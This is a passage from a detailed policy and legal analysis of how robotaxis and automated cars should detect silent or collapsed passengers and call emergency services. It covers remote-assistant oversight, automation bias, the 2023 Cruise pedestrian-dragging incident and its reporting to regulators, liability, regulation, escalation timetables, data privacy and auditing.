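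Extending the 30-second rule to every passenger call would be expensive, because many callers only want to change a destination or find a lost phone. Applying it only to an emergency button would be more practical, although Finland's experience with SOS buttons suggests that many people would press it by accident.

### Meaningful human control

A person can take part in a decision without having much influence over it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven addressed this problem in a theory of meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their theory sets two conditions. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons as they change. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. *Operationalising Meaningful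 Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) applies both conditions to driving.

A decision to call emergency services meets the tracking condition if it would change in response to relevant reasons, such as the passenger clearly breathing normally or having competently refused help. A human assistant who can't see the passenger's chest will miss the first reason. An assistant who must call 911 after a third unanswered question can't act on normal breathing even if the camera shows it. A crash sensor that calls 112 without a human check may meet the condition better, because a severe crash is a good reason to call and engineers deliberately chose the threshold that triggers the call.

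Suryana's simulator experiments suggest that behavioural measurements can capture some aspects of tracking but can't establish tracing on their own. A log entry showing that an assistant pressed "confirm" therefore doesn't prove that the assistant understood the alert.

Suryana also argues that people supervising automated driving will feel responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially dangerous. If the same is true of remote assistants, this is a serious problem, because an assistant may see dozens of healthy, sleeping passengers for every one who is ill.

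### Do people overrule automated alerts?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than the evidence justifies. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed it about two-thirds of the time, although other instruments showed it was wrong.

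Studies in medicine show a smaller effect in the same direction. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

People also ignore alerts, especially when most are unimportant. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, often with good reason. But false alarms don't always make people careless. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied collision warnings given to air traffic controllers. Nearly half were false, yet the controllers did not seem to respond less where false warnings were more common.

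None of these studies involved remote assistants, so it is unclear which tendency is stronger among them. An assistant who has seen many passengers who were only asleep could dismiss an alert too quickly. A strict protocol, and the fact that a needless 911 call costs the company almost nothing, would make the assistant less likely to dismiss it.

Even an ideal assistant can't catch an emergency the software misses if they look only when it raises an alert. Suppose the software flags 90% of ill passengers and 5% of healthy ones. Assistants then call for help for 95% of the flagged passengers who are ill and dismiss the alerts for 80% of those who are healthy.

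| | Software alone | Software, then an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ill passengers who get a call | 90% | 85.5% |
| Healthy passengers who get a needless call | 5% | 1% |

In this invented example, the human check prevents four-fifths of needless calls but raises the share of emergencies missed from 10% to 14.5%. To reduce missed emergencies, a company needs a second way to notice them, such as a help button or a routine check on anyone still in the car after a trip.

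People can also introduce mistakes. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, US crash investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had assured the senator that their driving systems would reject dangerous advice, but in this case the software did not.

Companies could measure how well their assistants judge alerts by mixing recordings with known outcomes into the live queue. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training and assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time, but its letter gives no results. Rewarding speed is reasonable for advice about a blocked lane, but it could discourage an assistant from taking another minute to check whether a passenger's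 chest is moving.

### The privacy cost of looking

Most passengers assistants check on are well. In the worked example, assistants check on 970 healthy people to find 30 who are ill. Some of the 970 will be drunk or partly undressed, and a passenger who sleeps through the check may never learn that a stranger watched them.

Watching riders continuously might catch a few more emergencies, such as a stroke in a passenger who seems to be asleep, but it would be far more intrusive. Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week in early 2026. If the average ride took 15 minutes, watching every one would take 100,000 hours a week, or full-time work for 2,500 people each watching one car at a time. Having staff look only after an alert or a request, as they do now, is much cheaper and leaves most riders alone.

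The letters describe some safeguards. Waymo bans personal devices on its operations floor and logs every interaction between an assistant and a vehicle. Zoox's assistants can't see riders' personal information, and Tesla's connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. These measures would make it harder for employees to share customers' recordings, as former Tesla employees said happened at their company, provided somebody examines the logs. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, where Senator Markey's office warns that foreign law may apply instead of American data protection rules.

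A company could reduce the intrusion further by having assistants speak first, open the camera only if nobody answers, and close it once the passenger responds. Most awake passengers would then never appear on an assistant's screen. The app could later tell passengers if somebody had looked at them. But an assistant who only listens may miss a drooping face in a passenger who says she is fine.

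## Who is responsible when the decision is wrong?

After a crash, the law requires the driver to stop, give their details and, in most American states, help anyone who is hurt. When nobody is driving, legislators have to assign these duties to someone else or decide what the car must do to fulfil them. They have concentrated on crashes and said much less about passengers who fall ill in an undamaged car.

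### Duties written for drivers

A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic or motor vehicle laws". After a collision, "the automated motor vehicle or any human operator" must follow the state's ordinary crash rules, which require reasonable help for injured people, including arranging transport to a doctor or hospital if they clearly need treatment or ask for it. A driverless car can do little to meet this duty except get someone to call 911. But a court can't fine a car, and hit-and-run offences generally require proof that the driver knew about the crash. The Texas law doesn't specify whose knowledge counts if the software detected an impact but no employee did.

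Under Florida's 2019 law, the automated driving system "shall be deemed to be the operator" while it is engaged. After a crash, the owner or someone acting for the owner can satisfy the duties to give information and help by promptly reporting the crash to the police. The duties are also satisfied if the vehicle can alert the police itself. Read literally, the law allows a report to the police to replace aid to the injured. North Carolina also expects the vehicle or its operator to call for medical help where appropriate, but doesn't specify who decides when it is.

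California defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. In a robotaxi, the operator is probably the company, but a lawyer could argue that it is the passenger who pressed the start button.

Germany requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres remotely. If the vehicle enters a minimal-risk state, for instance by stopping with its hazard lights on, the supervisor must immediately contact the occupants and take any measures needed for road safety. This comes closer than the American laws to a duty to check on passengers, but it doesn't cover a passenger who collapses while the car drives on normally. A supervisor who watches that happen and does nothing could probably still be prosecuted under German criminal law, which makes it an offence to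 fail to give necessary and reasonable help in an accident.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a responsible person on board. A passenger's collapse would surely count as such a problem, but the Act leaves the detailed duties to regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full system working only in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold important safety information from regulators. A 2023 collision in San Francisco shows why legislators might want such an offence.

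### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman who was crossing a street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's conduct.

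The woman landed in the car's lane about 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car began braking only in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car then responded worse than an attentive driver would have. Its software registered a collision, but the laser sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It therefore chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

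The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove off with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. According to the software engineer Luu's notes on the law firm's report, firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free her at 9:40 p.m. She survived with serious injuries.

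Remote staff had almost no time to intervene because the car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. One remote assistant in Arizona later described seeing and hearing bumps, and another said the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify either statement. Cruise's chief operating officer, however, wrote the next morning that the car had moved before remote assistance connected. Nobody at Cruise seems to have questioned these assistants for eight days.

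Other evidence also reached the company's leaders slowly. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled. Police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had driven on after the impact, probably with the woman under it. More than 100 employees knew by the time the company began briefing officials that morning.

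In those briefings, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to answer any questions. The engineer's internet connection failed at important moments in the meetings with the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator and the California DMV. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The federal regulator received the video that afternoon, but the DMV waited ten days for it. City transport, police and fire officials, who saw the video without interruptions, asked about the dragging themselves. Meanwhile, Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

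According to Luu, Cruise also left the dragging out of its written one-day and ten-day reports. It sent the one-day report to the federal regulator about two hours after engineers had shown senior leaders a chart of the car's movements. Nobody had told the paralegal who filed the ten-day report to add the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive resigned, as OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports. Cruise also recalled the software in 950 cars and later cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

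Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and had not interviewed any regulators. The Justice Department investigation mentioned in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* ended with Cruise admitting in November 2024 that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreeing to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's finding, because Cruise made it against its own interests.

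### The car's mistake and the company's

The car's mistake was to act on a guess about where the woman was. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, but if a car has hit a person and its software can't locate them, moving is usually far more dangerous than waiting. The same error could affect a decision to call for help, so software that can mistake a woman under the car for one beside it shouldn't be allowed to decide that she doesn't need an ambulance. Any collision with a person should lead to an emergency call unless somebody has checked on them.

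Cruise had the only complete recording and chose who saw which part and when. Better software would not have corrected the company's mistake. A regulator needs the whole recording by a fixed deadline, with a written account of anything important in it. The recording that the California DMV requires covers only the time before a collision, and the car dragged the pedestrian afterwards. The DMV can ask for later footage, but this rule alone would not guarantee that any existed.

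### Liability for four errors

The same company may make, operate and own a robotaxi, whereas a private car usually has a separate maker and owner. The table shows what each party could be liable for.

| Error | Maker | Operator | Owner | Emergency service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | A defective sensor or trigger | Not checking on a passenger, or not calling | Ignoring a warning that the system is broken | Mishandling a call it has accepted |
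| Needless call | A button that is too easy to press by accident | Reporting an emergency that staff know is false | Making false calls deliberately | Careless damage or unlawful force on arrival |
| Unjustified disclosure | Software that sends data it should not | Giving data to someone with no right to it | Publishing video of a passenger | Leaking the call or a crew's video |
| Refusal to disclose | Withholding design records from a court | Defying a warrant or a regulator | Destroying the car's recorder | Refusing a patient's lawful request for records |

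A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused them harm. American courts commonly hold that a passenger carrier must help a passenger it knows, or has reason to know, is ill. A robotaxi company probably has the same duty. A passenger who is still in the car nearly an hour after the trip, as Ditto Kasendar was, gives the company a reason to check, but a stroke with no obvious signs halfway through a trip may not.

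Causation is harder to prove. In the earlier example, waiting two minutes lowered the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest from 50% to about 44%. Of the patients who died after such a delay, only about one in ten would have lived without it. A family normally has to show that the delay more likely than not caused the death, so it would lose in this case. Some American states, however, compensate people for a lost chance of survival. If the family sues the maker, it must prove a defect instead of carelessness, often by showing that a safer design was feasible, but it must still show that the defect caused the harm.

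Emergency services have more legal protection. Many American states make them liable only for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Kent v Griffiths* (2000) that an ambulance service was liable after it accepted a call about a woman with asthma and then, without good reason, took about 40 minutes to arrive. Whether a service owes a duty may therefore depend on whether it accepted the call.

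Needless calls rarely lead to liability. A passenger would struggle to win damages for a call that staff made in good faith, and making a false report is generally a crime only if the caller knows it is false. American cities usually can't sue a careless company for the cost of an ordinary emergency response unless a law allows it.

A rider seeking compensation for an unjustified disclosure must identify the law or promise that the company broke and, in many cases, prove actual harm. A rider who lost her job because her employer saw a cabin video would have a much stronger claim than one who was only upset that a stranger had seen it. European data protection law allows compensation for distress, but the rider must still prove the distress.

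Whether it is wrong to withhold data depends on who is asking. A company may be right to refuse a detective who has no warrant, but it can be penalized for contempt if it defies a court order. If staff won't tell paramedics where the car is, the refusal counts as a missed emergency.

A company that refuses to share its logs can also prevent an injured person from proving any of the other claims. A new European product liability directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive covers products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026.

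### Who should pay for needless calls?

Since cities can seldom recover these costs in court, they need another way to share them. Bryant Walker Smith complains that local governments subsidise robotaxis. The clearest example is a sleeping passenger, whom a taxi driver would wake at no cost to the city. Cities also pay for training. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, told Bloomberg that his crews can't be expected to look up each company's vehicle during a four-minute response, TTNews reports. He wants one standard procedure for all companies' vehicles.

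David Margines replied for Waymo that a taxi driver may not know how to respond to an emergency. His reply is about the rider's safety, not the city's budget, so both men could be right. A passenger with chest pain may be better off with a trained assistant, and the city may still pay for visits to dozens of healthy people. Waymo's claim also needs evidence. Researchers could compare how soon someone calls 911 and how patients fare when people fall ill in taxis and in robotaxis, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

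Waymo could fairly answer that cities also send crews to people asleep on buses without billing the bus company. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, as Waymo claims, they also save cities some ambulance trips. The subsidy is therefore the cost of the extra calls minus any savings from fewer crashes. No city has published enough data to calculate it.

Charging a robotaxi company for each needless call would give it a reason to prevent them. Many American cities already charge for repeated false burglar alarms. But a charge could also make the company hesitate to call for help, and that would risk a passenger's life, whereas a shop owner who hesitates to report a burglary mostly risks their own stock.

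A small charge on every trip avoids this problem, because calling costs the company nothing extra. At the invented price of $1,000 per needless call used earlier, 99 needless calls would cost $99,000, or 10 cents a trip over a hypothetical 990,000 trips. The city could lower the charge for companies that send their own attendants to wake passengers. It shouldn't bill the passengers, since some would then be afraid to ask for help.

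### What California can punish and count

California's rules could show how large the problem is, but they mostly cover driving. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had no power to make the company shrink its fleet, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut, according to the California State Assembly.

The DMV can now impose such a cut itself. It can also require a company to put a test driver or support worker in its cars. It may suspend or revoke a company's permit with 30 days' notice if the company has submitted misleading information or failed to answer a request. It can act immediately if the company has misrepresented the safety of its driving system or if its cars are an imminent hazard. The company may ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but an immediate suspension stays in force until then.

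These powers would fit much of what Cruise did, but they are less useful against minor failures because they restrict a company's permit and don't include fines. The California State Assembly also notes that the notices police can issue for traffic violations have no set penalty.

Companies with driverless taxis on the road must report:

- crashes, in the federal format and by the federal deadlines, even if the federal government drops its own requirement;
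- every quarter, the miles each vehicle has driven;
- every quarter, each time a car got stuck in a traffic lane and a person had to drive or retrieve it, including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle;
- police notices, within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks them as urgent.

None of these reports has to include 911 calls about passengers. If a car parks safely at the end of a trip and its passenger won't wake, the car hasn't crashed or got stuck in traffic, so the call doesn't appear in the state's figures. The California DMV can request information about "emergency response interactions", but the rule ties such requests to possible violations, unapproved operation and similar safety problems. A company could argue that a sleeping passenger is none of these. A short quarterly report on the number of trips and 911 calls, and what the crews found, would fill this gap without naming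 passengers.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to regulating the decision about an emergency call. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls made by people, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

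These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to safety software in cars that need approval under European vehicle law. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The 2028 date therefore doesn't by itself impose them on an automated driving system.

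Software in an emergency call centre that ranks incoming eCalls by urgency would clearly be high-risk. Software in a car that decides whether to call at all probably would not, because there is no call yet to classify. Private service centres fall between these two cases. If a centre's software sorts calls from people who have pressed the SOS button, it is classifying emergency calls made by people, so the high-risk duties should apply. If it sorts only automatic crash calls, it is less certain whether those duties apply, although an unconscious driver depends on the software even more.

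## How can the vehicle's freedom to decide be limited?

Laws on crashes, permits and AI mostly let the company decide when a vehicle should call for help for a silent passenger. The company, or a regulator through more specific rules, can limit what the vehicle may decide by itself. Either could set a fixed trigger that always leads to a call, require the occupant's consent, require a person to confirm the decision, or have the vehicle escalate in stages with time limits.

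### Four designs in four situations

| Design | Severe crash, no reply | Sleeping passenger | Conscious refusal | Lost connection to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Calls at once | Calls needlessly if silence is the trigger; misses an ill passenger if only a crash is | Calls anyway | Calls directly if any network is in range |
| Consent required | Never calls | Never calls, even if the passenger is ill | Respects the refusal, even a confused one | Asks, and calls directly if the passenger agrees |
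| Human confirmation | Calls once an employee responds | The employee first tries to wake the passenger | The employee can judge whether the passenger is competent | Makes no call, because nobody can confirm it |
| Staged escalation | Calls at once only if strong evidence skips the early steps | Asks, checks, then calls | Stops if a person finds the refusal competent | Continues on the car's own timer, then calls directly |

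The designs differ most when nobody acts. If the occupant is unconscious and no employee is free, the car makes no call under a consent rule or mandatory confirmation, but it does under a fixed trigger or a timer. A designer could fix the consent rule by treating silence as consent, but the car would then also call emergency services when an occupant was sleeping too heavily to respond.

Fixed triggers work well when the evidence is strong or a mistake does little harm. CTIF's *Euro NCAP’s 2026 protocol*, an article from an international fire services' association, describes a crash test that checks whether locked doors unlock automatically after an impact. Unlocking them doesn't require anyone's consent. Silence is a much weaker trigger. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* reports that during Cruise's trials in San Francisco, staff called 911 three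 times in a couple of months because riders did not answer the voice link, and responders found them dozing. Employees made those calls, but a protocol that requires a call after an unanswered question works much like a fixed trigger.

A person can consider circumstances that no trigger covers. In InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped’ Inside a Waymo*, a man who found a passenger asleep in the car said he had reached a remote assistant, who would not unlock it for him. If his account is right, the refusal was sensible, since the assistant could hardly tell a rescuer from a thief. But mandatory human confirmation requires a working connection and an available employee, and during San Francisco's blackout even the city's dispatchers spent long periods on hold.

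Staged escalation combines parts of the other designs, so it can go wrong in more ways. Always starting with a question wastes time after a severe crash, so a vehicle should keep a fixed trigger for severe crashes. Somebody also has to choose the waiting times.

### A timetable for children in parked cars

The most precise existing timetable for a car's response covers children left in parked cars. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) gives points to cars that follow it. The first warning must start within 15 seconds of the driver locking the car. If the child is still inside, a stronger warning should start within 90 seconds of the end of the first and repeat at least once a minute for at least 20 minutes. To earn extra points, the car must also act within ten minutes of locking, or within five minutes of the first stronger warning. It can cool the cabin, unlock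 the doors or contact someone who can rescue the child.

Some evidence supports the ten-minute limit. Euro NCAP's *CPD Test and Assessment Protocol*, an earlier version of the rules, cites a finding by the German motoring club ADAC that a car can become dangerously hot in 15 minutes. However, the driver may delay the first warning once, by up to ten minutes. On one reading of the 2026 rules, the car could then wait nearly 17 minutes before acting, unless it measured the temperature and acted as soon as that became critical.

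Cancelling a warning never postpones the intervention. This protects a child whose parent silences the alarm out of habit. Drivers can switch the system off for up to 30 days at a time, after which it comes back on unless they confirm their choice.

Many cars still lack these systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles* covers 113 cars rated under the 2025 rules, of which 31% detected a child directly and 27% inferred one from other signs. It also reports that 60% of vehicles intervene as well as warn, which presumably means 60% of the cars with a system, since only 58% had one.

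### A timetable for a silent adult

Nobody appears to have published comparable times for a silent adult. The sequence below is a proposal for a robotaxi passenger who stays in the car after the trip and shows no other sign of trouble. Times run from the first question.

| Step | What happens | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The trip is over, the doors are shut and someone is still inside | One minute after arrival | Assumption |
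| Question | The car turns up the lights and asks, aloud and on the screen, whether the passenger is all right | At the start, then louder at 30 seconds | Assumption |
| Alert | The car alerts a remote assistant, who must respond | Alert at 1 minute, response by 1 minute 30 seconds | Assumption; California sets the same 30 seconds for calls from emergency officials |
| Remote check | The assistant speaks, then opens the camera and looks for breathing | Up to 2 minutes | Dutch data show the cost of delay; nobody has measured how many passengers the check wakes |
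| Call | The assistant calls 911, or the car does if nobody has made a decision | By 3 minutes 30 seconds | Sum of the steps above |
| Data released | Location, description of the car, number of occupants, breathing if known | With the call | Finnish dispatchers valued location; the rest is a judgement |
| Cancelling | A clear answer stops the sequence; after the call, only the dispatcher can recall the crew | Any time | Adapted from the rules for children |

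Under this timetable, someone would have called emergency services for Ditto Kasendar within five minutes of his arrival. Stronger evidence of an emergency, such as a cry for help, would trigger the call immediately. If the silent person is driving a private car, the car has to stop first. Euro NCAP gives credit for this in its 2026 ratings. A top rating also requires a physical SOS control, according to *Euro NCAP*, an article from the European road safety group ETSC. A dazed driver can find a button more easily than an item in a touchscreen menu.

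The earlier worked example gives a rough way to check the waiting time. Three of its 1,000 silent passengers were in cardiac arrest. At the example's invented prices, waiting another half-minute costs about $46,000 in lives if each of those three had a 10% chance of surviving after an immediate call, and about $228,000 if the chance were 50%. A needless call costs $1,000, so the extra half-minute is worthwhile only if at least 46 more healthy passengers wake during it, or 229 at the higher survival rate. Companies could use their existing records to count how many passengers wake in each half-minute.

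A drowsy passenger should not be able to cancel help just by tapping the screen. If a passenger presses "I'm fine" but is still in the car two minutes later, the car should ask again. If she refuses help aloud, a human assistant rather than software should judge whether she is competent to refuse.

The most debatable step is the automatic call when no assistant responds. It protects passengers when the company has too few staff, but in a blackout it could add dozens of unchecked calls to an emergency call centre's busiest hour. Dispatchers should at least be told that no person has looked at the passenger, so that they can prioritise the call accordingly. American call centres would have to agree to this in advance, and some might reasonably refuse.

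### Limits on data

A car can analyze cabin video on its own computer and send out only a conclusion, for example that the passenger isn't moving and the belt is fastened. The company's servers then hold no recordings for employees to browse or hackers to steal. But an assistant who receives only the conclusion can't correct the software's mistakes, so the car should show the assistant live video if the passenger doesn't answer.

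The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) recommends blurring the faces of people outside the car as cameras record them. The manufacturers and experts consulted for it thought this could very likely be done without affecting how the vehicle works. Blurring is less suitable inside the cabin, because an assistant may need to detect a drooping face or blue lips.

With deletion by default, the system deletes ordinary video after a short, fixed period unless an event marks it for keeping. The company then can't reuse it for advertising, and the police can't obtain it months later. But deletion also destroys evidence of missed emergencies, because the system marks only what it detects. If a passenger has a mild stroke, walks home confused and goes to hospital the next day, a one-hour limit leaves no video to study. A three-day limit would probably preserve many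 such cases, although that number is also an assumption.

Location records raise the same conflict over a longer period. The UK Government considers 39 months a good guide for how long to keep them. The Law Commissions, which advise it on law reform, had proposed that period for insurance, probably because people in England usually have three years to sue over an injury. The records let an investigator check whether a car was present at an incident that somebody reports late. They also show more than three years of a regular rider's movements, so the company should store them apart from riders' accounts and log every search that links the two.

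Separate permissions for rescue and product improvement would prevent the kind of all-or-nothing choice that General Motors allegedly gave its customers. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed, recommended factory settings that block the collection of data not needed for safety until the driver turns it on. The drawback is a smaller and perhaps less representative set of clips for training software to recognise emergencies.

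British rules on location data require consent from every user, including passengers, unless the data is anonymous. The UK Government left open whether a car must ask again when somebody new gets in, but emergency help shouldn't depend on how that question is settled.

A fixed emergency message, like eCall's minimum set of data, stops a company from adding a passenger's name or trip history just because it has them. But the message may omit something rescuers need, so regulators have to be able to revise it. For example, Euro NCAP now awards cars up to five of its 30 occupant-monitoring points if their eCall message includes the number of people detected. To earn the points for adults, the car must also count those not wearing seat belts, whom the older seat-belt count missed.

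Access to the cabin camera can also expire. A dispatcher who asks to see the passenger could receive a live view that closes when the crew arrives, so nobody at the call centre can return to it out of curiosity. The company can record in a written note when the passenger last responded, which doctors may still need to know because clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke normally has to begin within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. For later investigations, it can keep a sealed copy of the video that staff may open only with the approval of a court or regulator.

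### False triggers, attacks and failures

An attacker might want to make a car call 911 for no reason, block a real call, or trick staff into opening a camera or a door. *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes attacks from outside, such as jamming or deceiving a sensor, and attacks through the vehicle's own ports and wireless links. The defences it lists include duplicate sensors, checks that a message comes from a genuine source, and software that looks for unusual activity. It also recommends giving each vehicle its own encryption keys and renewing them regularly, so that one stolen key does not expose the whole fleet.

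Duplicate sensors help only if the designer decides what happens when they disagree. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of two independent sensors detects 95% of severe crashes and gives a false alarm on one trip in 1,000. If the car calls emergency services only when both sensors agree, false alarms fall to one in a million trips, but the car misses almost 10% of severe crashes. If either sensor is enough, the car misses only 0.25% of severe crashes, but false alarms double to about one in 500 trips. Real sensors often fail together, for instance when they share a power supply. A sensitive trigger is more acceptable in a car that can ask its occupants whether they are hurt.

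If 200 cars in a fleet reported crashes within a minute, the cause would probably be a software fault or an attack. The company should warn the call centre at once, but it shouldn't block the calls automatically, since an earthquake could produce the same pattern.

A car should treat a covered camera or a broken microphone as missing information, not as a sign that the passenger is well. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving suggested that a vehicle check its systems and its connection before offering automated driving. A robotaxi could likewise check its emergency link and not pick anyone up if the link has failed. This would occasionally leave people waiting at the kerb, which could matter late at night.

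If the link to the company fails during a trip, the timer should keep running in the car, which can then call the emergency number over any available network. If there is no signal, a car that works normally and has not hit anyone may do better to drive on until it finds one. A damaged car, or one that may have hit a person, should stay where it is, turn on its hazard lights and keep trying to call. It could also display a message asking passers-by to call. Euro NCAP requires a similar warning for children, displayed inside the car and visible from outside. Because a message about a helpless adult could also attract thieves, it should appear only after every attempt to call has failed.

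### Auditing the decisions

An auditor needs a log of each alert showing what set it off, when the car asked the passenger, what the passenger answered, what input the assistant received, which software version was running, what data left the car and who received it. The log should also show whether the decision to call came from a person, a fixed rule or learned software. Without this log, the public can't check conflicting accounts of who called 911, such as those from the OECD and Bloomberg. A code can replace the passenger's name, since most audits don't need the name.

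The rate of needless calls is easy to calculate by dividing their number by the number of trips. To find missed emergencies, an auditor could review a random sample of trips that raised no alert, but emergencies are so rare that the sample would seldom include one. If a reviewer watches 3,000 such trips and finds nothing, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, reviewers would have to watch about 300,000 trips, nearly all of them taken by healthy people who have a right to privacy.

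It is better to start from the emergencies. A health authority could use ambulance and hospital records to identify patients who fell ill in a robotaxi, and an independent body could compare those cases with the company's logs. Testers could also ride as passengers and stop responding, after warning the call centre. These tests would measure the delays and show whether anyone checks on the passenger, but nobody can safely simulate a cardiac arrest well enough to trigger a breathing sensor.

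Companies should report the longest delays as well as the average. If 95 passengers wait one minute for an assistant and five wait 53 minutes, the average is 3.6 minutes, even though no passenger waited 3.6 minutes.

An average can also hide differences between groups of passengers. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, recommend testing vehicles' AI for unequal performance by skin tone, gender, age and other characteristics. For emergency calls, an auditor should compare the groups on needless calls and missed calls separately. A deaf passenger who doesn't hear the question may get a needless visit from firefighters, as may an older passenger with a faint voice. Software trained on younger people may mistake an older passenger's heart attack for sleep. Assistants can also be biased, for instance if one more readily classifies a young man as drunk than as ill.

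To measure such differences in real trips, the company would have to record characteristics it otherwise has no reason to know. The UK Government suggests that checking collisions and near misses for discrimination could be a lawful reason to process a pedestrian's detected gender. Testing cabin systems with paid volunteers would reveal many of the same problems without classifying every passenger.

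Companies shouldn't be the only ones to check their own results, and car safety ratings offer a model for outside review. Under Euro NCAP's *CPD Evaluation* (2025), laboratories check the manufacturer's claims about child detection, including warnings, delays and cancellation. For driver monitoring, Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) adds a drive on real roads, after which the organisation can withhold or withdraw points if a feature causes serious problems for drivers. However, these ratings are voluntary and meant for car buyers. For robotaxis, a regulator would have to make the tests a condition of the permit, alongside the existing reports on crashes and stuck cars.

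### Where four sets of recommendations stop short

The German commission, AI4People, the Joint Research Centre and the UK Government all recommend privacy protections, security against attack and some form of outside scrutiny. They did not reach these recommendations entirely independently. Christoph Lütge sat on the German commission and is the first author of *AI4People*, and both *AI4People* and the Joint Research Centre's report follow the same seven requirements from a European expert group on AI. All four concentrate on driving, so their advice on a collapsed passenger is mostly indirect.

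The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gives human life top priority when a hazard is unavoidable, which favours calling emergency services for a passenger who has said nothing. It also states that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom, and compares commands that a driver must obey to a care robot forcing a patient to take medicine. This is a good argument for respecting a competent passenger's refusal of help. The commission does not explain how likely an emergency must be before protecting life outweighs leaving someone alone, so the case of the silent passenger remains unsettled.

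Its rule that users decide whether to pass on their data has a similar gap, since an unconscious user can't decide. Another rule requires the vehicle to reach a "safe condition" without human help in an emergency. A parked car is safe for other traffic but may be dangerous for a passenger in cardiac arrest. Waymo tells riders who feel threatened that the car may stay stopped until police arrive, which could be the wrong response if the attacker is outside.

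Lütge and colleagues are more specific about overriding the vehicle. They would let a driver intervene at any time at lower levels of automation, but in highly automated cars only when this does not undermine safety. An impaired driver would first have to confirm the request. The same requirement could apply to a drunk passenger who tries to cancel an emergency call. They also advise making personal data untraceable before sending it to third parties, but this can't apply to an emergency message, which is useful only if it leads rescuers to a particular person. They acknowledge that rights will conflict and ask policymakers to decide which takes priority. They ask policymakers and industry to define when a vehicle should stop for an incapacitated driver, such as one who has had a stroke.

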